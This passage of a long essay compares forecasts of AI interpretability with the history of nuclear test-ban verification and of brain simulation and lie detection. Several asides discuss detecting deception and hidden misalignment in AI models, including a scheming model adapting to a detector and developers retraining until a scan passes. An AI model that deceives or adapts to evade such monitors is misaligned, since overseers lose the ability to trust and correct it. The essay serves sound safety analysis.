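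People can also overcorrect. In early 2026 a forecaster predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A month later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster wrote *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

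Expert opinion on interpretability has been just as unsettled. In April 2025 Amodei thought the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Over the next 20 months Nanda, Engels and colleagues, and then Lindsey's team, turned away from trying to explain models completely. Over the same period, Cammarata became much more hopeful about complete explanations.

Amodei thought the obstacle was superposition, which sparse autoencoders had begun to overcome. Cammarata now rejects that explanation, although he helped find the circuit that became a standard example of superposition. He knows of no second published example. Newsroom America noted that his essay drew both praise and scepticism. If he is right, the field spent years trying to get around a problem that mostly did not exist, and the tool may be closer than it seemed; otherwise, some of the current optimism is misplaced.

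This is a reason to use the race to test assumptions, and not to put 37.5% in a safety case, but it doesn't show that Amodei's 5 to 10 years is too short or too long. Forecasts of AI progress have a measure that can prove them wrong within months. Interpretability has no equivalent yet, so if a company announced a working "MRI for AI" in 2030, outsiders might be unable to tell whether Amodei had been right.

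## What happened when arms control counted on better monitoring?

In 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, although nobody could yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Seismologists had largely solved that problem by the end of the 1960s, but by then the governments had settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests. They kept testing for almost thirty years. Arms control has worked better where governments limited only what they could already check.

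In arms control, verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement. The test-ban negotiators, like AI developers today, had to decide how much to rely on a tool that researchers were still building.

### A network planned from one explosion

Nuclear tests in the air or the sea produce radioactive debris, sound and radio waves that distant instruments can detect. A deep underground test may produce only seismic waves. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (kt). A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.

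In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier. To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts planned to use the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations.

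The experts estimated that existing stations could identify 90% of events only if they were at least as large as a 20 kt explosion. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kt would take about 650 stations, a number the Soviet delegation refused to consider. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network was supposed to identify 90% of events of 5 kt or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, estimated at 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in the conference report, which is quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

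The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that effective supervision of a ban "would be technically possible". He proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop American tests for a year once they began.

Critics thought the experts had made monitoring sound too easy. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted to continue testing, complained that they had not discussed deliberate cheating. He wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" in a contest with the police.

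### More data and a bigger hole

The estimate lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests, which included several underground explosions. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet delegation that the planned network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kt, rather than 5 kt. They also thought that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size.

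Then physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how a country might hide a test. If it set off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and much less energy would escape as seismic waves. They called this decoupling and calculated that it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one.

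A White House panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Even that was serious, because a network that could identify a 5 kt test would miss a decoupled test of up to 50 kt.

Eisenhower discussed the problem with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the spring of 1959. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the president's science adviser, James Killian, said that, leaving concealment aside, simple improvements could already make the network perform as well at 10 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at 5, and that three years of research would fully restore the promised performance.

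Macmillan suggested signing a comprehensive ban anyway. The draft treaty let a country withdraw if it was not satisfied with the control system, so he thought it might be safe to sign and leave later if necessary. Eisenhower replied that world opinion would make that right very difficult to use. An AI developer that releases a model and promises to withdraw it if a tool is late may find that pressure from customers makes the promise similarly difficult to keep.

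### The same data, two answers

In late 1959 the two sides sent scientists back to Geneva to examine the Hardtack II data. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists disagreed strictly along national lines about instruments, theories and statistics. The Americans stressed how hard detection would be. The Soviet scientists, whose government wanted an immediate ban, defended the more hopeful 1958 estimates.

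Their main disagreement was about seismic magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which each whole step means a tenfold increase in the size of the wave. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept them. With *Y* as the yield in kilotons, the two sides fitted different lines to the same five explosions:

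American: magnitude = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

A 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet line. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, that gap greatly affected the monitors' job. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000.

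Both sides were partly right. A 1981 formula cited by Richards and Zavales, based on many more Nevada tests, gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between their estimates. Finding this out required more explosions of known size, because more argument over the same five would not have settled the question.

The scientists sometimes took inconvenient positions within their own delegations. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present the decoupling theory because he thought it was correct. The Soviet delegation first refused to discuss it and then suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

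### What the research programme found

The Berkner panel also recommended a large increase in research. Until then, the US government had given academic seismology about $0.7 million a year. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, plus money for experimental explosions, and the government largely provided it. Barth puts the increase in the early 1960s at more than thirtyfold. The programme, Vela, paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose data also provided much of the evidence for the theory of plate tectonics.

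Its scientists could check their methods against explosions whose time, place and size they already knew. One was Gnome, a 3 kt test in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961. The scientists had expected salt to weaken the signal, but it was stronger than that of an earlier 5 kt test in Nevada. The Soviet Union had proposed that inspectors search only the 200 square kilometres around an event's estimated position, and the stations' estimate for Gnome was so far off that the test lay outside that area. The stations also put its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under the proposed rules, monitors would have classed Gnome as an earthquake.

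The Gnome test damaged confidence in monitoring, but it taught seismologists that seismic waves travel at different speeds under different regions, and that they could correct for this where they had the data. If they had tested their methods only on events of unknown origin, they might have recorded an explosion like Gnome as a deep earthquake and never noticed the mistake.

Other results were encouraging. Seismometers in deep boreholes proved five to ten times more sensitive than those on the surface. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and by August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. That month a panel under Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, estimated that the proposed network could detect tests as small as 1.5 to 3 kt in the volcanic rock of Nevada, but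 that tests in loose soil would have to reach 10 to 20 kt to be detected.

Killian's forecast had therefore turned out fairly well, at least for detection, but the network still had to be built. In March 1962 American and British experts predicted that the Geneva system would reach magnitude 3.75, but not much before 1965, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

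Decoupling also turned out to be harder than the theory suggested. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 confirmed that it worked, but it reduced the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. In 1962 Vela's managers planned a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kt, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

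### The treaty that left underground tests out

While the scientists worked, the three powers observed an informal moratorium on testing, with no agreed monitoring. The Soviet Union ended it in August 1961 and immediately began its largest test series so far, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. Better seismometers would not have detected the Soviet preparations, because such work produces no seismic signal.

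By early 1963 the argument had narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The United States wanted 8 to 10 visits, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3. In 1960 American officials had thought that inspecting 30% of unidentified seismic events would be enough to deter cheating. That share of the 10 to 15 events they now expected above magnitude 4.75 would be between three and five visits. This comparison makes Khrushchev's offer look slightly better than it was, because by 1963 the United States also wanted to ban smaller tests, which would have meant more unidentified events to check.

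The three governments gave up on banning underground tests and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but had no provisions for verification. Each country would monitor the others with its own instruments, which could already detect most of the banned tests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win the support of the military, President Kennedy promised better monitoring and a vigorous programme of underground testing.

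Identifying explosions took a few years longer than detecting them. The 1958 plan depended on the direction of first motion, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides it. The method that worked compares seismic waves that travel through the deep Earth with those that spread along the surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce deep waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Seismologists published early evidence for this in 1963, too late to affect the treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

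Pessimistic estimates were also far off. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, about one a week. A comprehensive ban faced other obstacles besides bad forecasts. American weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies, and the Senate might have rejected a ban anyway. But opponents' best technical argument rested on doubts about seismology, and it turned out to be much weaker than it had looked.

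### A limit that nobody could measure

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could easily detect explosions of that size and tell them from earthquakes, but they could not agree on how to measure a Soviet test's yield from thousands of kilometres away.

Signal strength depends on the rock around the bomb and on the route the waves take. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that later research produced:

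Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

East Kazakhstan, the main Soviet site: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150 kt test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kt, which would suggest that the Soviet Union had far exceeded the limit. American analysts made some adjustment for the difference between the two sites, but argued for years about how large it should be.

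As a result, the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The scientists put instruments in the ground near the bomb and compared the results with distant seismic readings. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it.

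The United States had many known explosions to study throughout this time, but they were in Nevada. A developer that tests a deception detector on one model and uses it on another takes a similar risk, and may find it just as hard to know how much to correct for the difference between them.

### The comprehensive ban

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions finally opened for signature in 1996. By then, seismologists expected a network of about 50 seismic stations to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. The organisation set up under the treaty has since built a network of about 300 stations that monitors seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that the organisation spent about $100 million on verification in 2020.

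The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States, have not. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small or hidden tests could escape detection. They also argued that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they still worked, an objection that would have applied even with perfect monitoring.

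A 2002 review by the US National Academies concluded that, with the full network running, a country could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt, even if it tried to decouple the explosion. A further review in 2012 found that monitoring had again improved substantially.

The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) notes that the first was in 2006 and that the country has not tested since 2017. North Korea announced the tests itself, which gave the monitors an independent check but also means that it was not trying very hard to conceal them.

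The table shows how the estimates changed. Its yields for the late 1960s and 1994 are approximate because they come from putting magnitudes into the later formulas for each site.

| Date | What the estimate covered | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | The proposed Geneva network | Identify 90% of events of 5 kt or more |
| January 1959 | The same network, after Hardtack II | Identify 90% of events only above about 20 kt |
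| August 1962 | The network in the American draft treaty, after early Vela research | Detect 1.5–3 kt in volcanic rock and 10–20 kt in loose soil |
| Late 1960s | Standard stations, using surface waves | Identify events of magnitude 4.5, about 5 kt in Nevada or 1 kt in East Kazakhstan |
| 1994 | The planned network for a comprehensive ban | Detect magnitude 3–3.5, about 0.3 kt or less in Nevada |
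| 2002 | The full network, against a country trying to hide a test | Nothing above 1–2 kt could be hidden with confidence |

Decoupling is still a concern. The United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly conducting decoupled tests. Rombach and Wirth treat those allegations as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*. Researchers are still using known explosions to improve their detection methods 67 years after the theory of decoupling appeared.

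### How good did verification have to be?

No monitoring system catches everything, so governments needed a standard for deciding when one was good enough. In the 1970s American officials asked whether an agreement was "adequately" verifiable, meaning that they could detect any violation large enough to threaten the country's security, in time to respond.

The Reagan administration wanted a standard that sounded stricter and called it "effective" verification. Nitze, who had run the 1962 panel, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. In practice this was close to the older standard, though the administration also insisted on much more intrusive inspections.

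Both standards depend on how much harm a violation could do before anyone reacted, and people can disagree about what is significant. Nitze's panel thought in 1962 that tests too small for the proposed network to detect would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design. Someone worried mainly about very large bombs could be satisfied with the same threshold. Richards and Zavales argue that scientists in these debates kept having to answer the political question of whether a given capability was acceptable.

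The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Baker reports that it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive materials from declared sites. It defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly what one bomb requires. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could make a weapon from the material. Critics say that a bomb needs less material than the IAEA assumes, and that modern equipment can enrich uranium much faster than was possible when the IAEA chose those intervals.

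### Where checking never matured

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but included no system for checking compliance. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and considered them of little military use.

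The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it disguised as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Countries spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still describes the convention as lacking formal verification.

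Monitors of biological weapons had little to measure. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. No instrument could detect violations the way seismometers did for nuclear test bans, so nobody had a basic tool to improve.

Counting individual nuclear warheads has run into a different obstacle, which is that the radiation measurements that can identify a warhead would also reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. This requires the owner to trust that the device is not leaking secrets and the inspector to trust that the owner has not rigged it. The three parties developed prototypes but never used the system.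 Britain and Norway began work on similar equipment in 2007 and tested it in exercises with mock weapons.

A more recent idea borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. In 2014 a Princeton-led team proposed firing neutrons through a warhead into a bank of detectors. The owner first secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that adding a genuine warhead's count would bring every detector to the same total. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only that total and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake leaves an uneven pattern. To stop the owner from loading false counts, the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the item being tested and which on a reference warhead.

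The team demonstrated the principle in 2016 with metal cubes. Even a perfect version of the method would only show that two objects match, so the inspector would still need another way to know that the reference warhead was real. The same lack of ground truth makes deception detectors hard to test.

Negotiators have mostly avoided the need for better monitoring by counting something easier. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers and missile defences instead of warheads, because satellites could already photograph silos and submarines. The Soviet Union had refused inspections, so each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the objects on top of a missile through a soft cover that hid their details. That treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must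 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Counting only what is easy to see can also be dangerous. The IAEA's early inspections covered the nuclear sites a country declared. Baker describes how Iraq came close to building a bomb in the late 1980s and early 1990s, doing some of the work in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, and that most countries could not develop the technology alone. The clean inspection reports were accurate about the declared sites but misleading as evidence about the whole country.

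The IAEA responded by taking environmental samples and negotiating wider rights of access. Its stronger system has had no known major failures, but there have also been few serious attempts to evade it. Establishing that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 countries under the stronger rules.

### What the successes had in common

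Test-ban monitoring had three advantages over biological verification. Researchers could set off explosions of known size and check their instruments against them. Governments paid for the work for decades, partly because they wanted to know about foreign weapons with or without a treaty. And until 1996, negotiators mostly set binding limits that their instruments could check. The exception was the 150 kt limit, which took sixteen years to ratify.

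Funding alone was not enough. Capable laboratories also worked for years on warhead verification, but neither side wanted to show the other a real warhead. Seismologists got some of their most useful data when countries allowed access they had previously refused, as in 1988.

Baker finds the same gradual pattern across nuclear arms control, where every one of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one already in use. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared sites. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. In each case, governments could see how a limited system performed before they relied on a more ambitious one.

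None of the successful agreements clearly depended on a monitoring tool that did not yet exist. The 1963 treaty and SALT I relied on instruments that already worked. The comprehensive test ban came closer to depending on a future tool, since countries signed it before the full monitoring network was built, but by then the science behind the network was supported by almost forty years of data.

Macmillan's proposal to sign a test ban in 1959 and withdraw if the control system proved inadequate most closely resembles an AI plan that counts on future interpretability. With hindsight it might have worked, because the technical forecast was roughly right, but that doesn't show it was a good bet at the time. The optimists of 1958 had data from only one explosion, and the identification method they were counting on failed. The forecast held up because of a different method that was not in the plan.

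### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Baker draws what he calls qualified optimism from this history, but about tracking hardware rather than interpretability. He proposes that countries verify AI agreements by tracking the specialised chips used to train large models, much as inspectors track uranium. Mechanisms built into the chips could show whether a developer had followed agreed rules for training. He thinks that with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy and cost would be no worse than those governments accepted for nuclear inspections. Records from the chips might show how a company trained a model, but not whether the model had acquired a hidden aim.

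He also lists ways in which AI is harder to verify. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and AI development has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to judge compliance by examining software. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, while interpretability is not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that when formal verification looks impossible, researchers tend to turn to other parts of the nuclear experience, such as transparency, shared norms and measures to build confidence.

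Deterrence is another difference, probably the most important for a safety case. The IAEA can accept a 5–10% miss rate because a government that expects to be caught nine times out of ten may decide not to cheat. But if hidden misalignment arises by accident in training, nobody chose it, so the risk of detection could not have prevented it. A good monitor might deter a scheming model from acting on its aims, but it would not make the model less likely to have them. So a miss rate that works well in a treaty may be much too high for deciding that a model is safe, as the earlier scan example suggests.

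The consequences of missing a violation also differ between arms control and AI. A country that got away with one small nuclear test would learn something about weapon design, but its rivals would usually have years to respond. Nobody knows how long a developer would have to respond after approving a dangerous model, or which violations would be small enough to ignore, since there is no unit for the severity of deception as there is for the size of an explosion.

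Seismologists also had the advantage that the rock stayed the same. Once they had worked out how waves travel under Kazakhstan, they could use the result for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and may have to recalibrate their interpretability tools each time. A country can dig a cavity to hide a nuclear test, but the Earth does not adapt to seismometers, whereas a model trained against a detector might adapt to it.

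The comparison is encouraging for AI in one respect, because developers have far better access to what they study than any arms inspector has had. Seismologists had to work from thousands of kilometres away, on events that a rival government controlled and might never repeat. A developer can record every activation in its own model, run the same prompt a million times and build as many test models as it can afford. But developers lack an undisputed example of what they are trying to detect, which the Rainier test gave seismologists.

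## What became of neuroscience's promises to explain and read the brain?

Interpretability researchers want to explain an AI model's behaviour from the activity inside it, and to detect deception without relying on what the model says. Neuroscientists have been trying to do both with brains for much longer. Their boldest promises failed. A €607 million European project did not simulate a human brain, and an American court did not let a jury hear brain-scan evidence that a defendant was honest. Neuroscientists have done better with small brains and narrow questions, though it took decades.

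### A human brain in ten years

In his talk *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), the neuroscientist Henry Markram described a working model of a tiny piece of rodent brain. His team had spent 15 years cataloguing neurons and the rules by which they connect. It ran the model on a supercomputer with the power of about 10,000 laptops, one for each neuron. Markram thought that a handful of equations covered the activity of the whole neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that the main thing missing was a very big computer. He said a human brain could be built "within 10 years". By his own figures, the neocortex contains about a million such pieces, so simulating it this way would have taken the power of ten billion laptops.

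The promise was vaguer in print. According to the summary of an article by Markram (2012), digital brains might represent a single brain cell "or even the whole brain" by 2020, a range wide enough to include almost any result. The formal goal was even more modest. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* records that the scientists behind the project proposed in 2012 to lay the technical foundations for a new, computer-based kind of brain research.

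The project began in 2013, expecting €1 billion. It received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, told the magazine that the project might never have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

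In 2014, within a year of the Human Brain Project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They argued that the project's narrow approach had put its goals at risk from the start. If a review could not fix this, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers, and they threatened a boycott. The letter soon had more than 800 signatures.

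Two reviews in March 2015 largely supported the critics. The Scientist quoted the European Commission's reviewers, who told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". Scientific American reported that a separate mediation committee of 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point, with two members dissenting. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the committee called the project "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about the likely health benefits, but fully backed its work on computing tools for neuroscience. The board replaced the executive committee with a larger group, and the project put much of its later effort into those tools.

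When the Human Brain Project's funding ended in September 2023, nobody had simulated a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) counted more than 2,500 publications from 155 institutions. Researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and put the maps on a shared platform, EBRAINS. They were also running a trial with 356 people in French hospitals to test whether a computer model of a patient's brain could help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. One of the most detailed reconstructions covered part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections, or 0.04% of the 100 trillion connections Markram had set out to model.

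The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) judged the project much more favorably than Frégnac did, crediting it with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience and praising its atlases, simulation platforms and brain-inspired computing. Both may be right, since the project did badly against the 2009 promise but well against the 2012 goal. Similarly, a company with an ambitious public vision for interpretability and a cautious written policy could later be judged against either one.

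The failed effort used up money and researchers' time but endangered nobody, because nobody had relied on the simulated brain before it existed. Markram had said that science could not go on experimenting on animals forever and would have to put its knowledge into a working model. If a drug regulator had dropped animal tests for that reason in 2013, expecting simulated brains by 2020, it would have been relying on a tool that did not yet exist, and patients would have borne the risk.

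### Screening for spies

Lie detection is the closest parallel to looking for deception in a model. The older method, the polygraph, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used it to screen staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether that made sense.

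The committee found 57 studies good enough to use. In these, the polygraph told lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". But all 57 concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which little depended on the result. In studies of real cases, researchers often had no independent way to know who had lied. The committee concluded that both kinds of study probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy. It also expected the test to do worse in screening, where the examiner does not know what an employee might be hiding and has to ask vague questions.

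The committee then calculated what would happen if an agency screened 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a hypothetical test better than the polygraph. The test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that, given one liar and one honest person, it would rate the liar as more suspicious 90% of the time. The agency could set the test to catch most spies or to spare most loyal staff. The last two rows of the table follow from the committee's figures.

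| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Before the test, each employee has a 0.1% chance of being a spy. With the gentler setting, passing lowers that chance only to 0.08%, so the agency learns almost nothing about the people it clears. With the stricter setting, it must investigate 1,606 people and still misses two spies.

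The same test would be far more useful to the police. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council found that the share of guilty people in the group affects the number of false alarms far more than the test's accuracy does.

An AI developer faces both situations. Testing a new model with a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, as in the earlier scan example, is more like testing a suspect, while monitoring a model's everyday work is more like screening staff. If one transcript in a million contained real deception, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms for every real case.

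Doctors deal with false alarms by giving everyone who fails a cheap test a more accurate one. The committee noted that no second test existed for the polygraph. AI developers are better off because they can read the whole transcript that triggered an alarm, rerun the prompt many times and search the training data for a cause. These checks don't help with cases the detector misses.

The theory behind the polygraph was also weak. A truthful person who is afraid of being disbelieved can react just as a liar does, and people can learn to alter their responses. The National Research Council judged that after almost a century of research, the field had not built up knowledge as a normal science does, and that further investment would bring only modest gains.

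Even so, the polygraph can be useful, because people who believe in it may confess or decide not to apply for the job. The committee had no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a dummy they believe is real. It worried more that security officials who also believed in the test might relax other precautions once employees had passed. The Department of Energy later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

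### Brain scans in court

In 2003 the committee thought that measuring the brain directly had good potential, but it was too early to know whether it would ever work in practice. A year later the scientist Steven Laken founded a company called Cephos, which sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are more active. Cephos advertised its technology as "unbiased and scientifically validated".

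The research behind it typically had participants pretend to steal a ring or a watch and then answer questions about the theft in the scanner, with a small payment if they got away with lying. Laken reported that such studies had identified deception with 86–97% accuracy. But accuracy fell to 71% in a 2009 study that used a mock act of sabotage meant to be more realistic, and in other work it dropped by almost 25 percentage points once people grew tired.

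These figures come from *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the first ruling by an American appeals court on whether fMRI lie detection was admissible in a criminal case. Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. He said he had acted in good faith, and his lawyer asked Laken to test him.

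On 30 December 2009 Laken scanned Semrau twice. A screen displayed each question with an instruction to answer truthfully or to lie. The first scan, about the billing codes, indicated that he was not deceptive. The second, about separate charges for testing patients' movements, indicated that he was. Semrau had complained of being very tired, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again two weeks later, in the evening. The result was "not deceptive", and Laken reported that such a finding was "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person".

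Laken explained the failed scan by saying that the method had a "huge false positive problem". In one study it had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. If that figure had applied to Semrau, and the scans were independent, an honest man would have had about a 1% chance of passing two out of three. So either Semrau was very lucky or the laboratory figure did not describe his test. Laken's report also gave 6% as the chance that a "deceptive" result was correct, which a statistician testified was wrong. *More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary on a forensic science blog, criticises the judgment itself for not making clear what each error rate refers to.

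The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence. Nobody had measured how often the method was wrong about real lies told by people who risked prison. Stranch doubted that anyone could measure it, because only Semrau knew whether he had been lying. Semrau was also 63, while the people in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. The scans could only indicate whether he was truthful overall, so he might have lied on the questions that mattered most. The jury, which never heard about the scans, convicted him on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on almost all the rest.

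The third scan troubled the court most, since the excuse for it could justify testing anyone until they passed. If a tool misses 20% of liars on each try and the results are independent, 49% of liars will pass within three tries. A developer that keeps retraining a model until a scan finds nothing runs a similar risk.

Prosecutors did not know about the test, so they could not ask their own questions, and if Semrau had failed, his lawyer would not have had to mention it. A company that audits its own model in private and publishes only the good results is in a position similar to Semrau's.

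A Maryland judge had rejected the same kind of evidence in a murder trial a month earlier, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) supported the appeals court's decision, at least given what scientists knew then. The appeals court had admitted DNA evidence in 1993, when it was still new, and in Semrau's case it accepted that a future technology might do better. The important difference between the two kinds of evidence is that a laboratory can check a DNA test on samples from people it has already identified.

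### The worm and the fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seemed a much easier problem because it has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published an almost complete diagram of how those neurons connect, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. The diagram helped researchers explain particular reflexes, such as how the worm backs away from a touch, but decades later nobody could use it to predict what a whole worm would do next.

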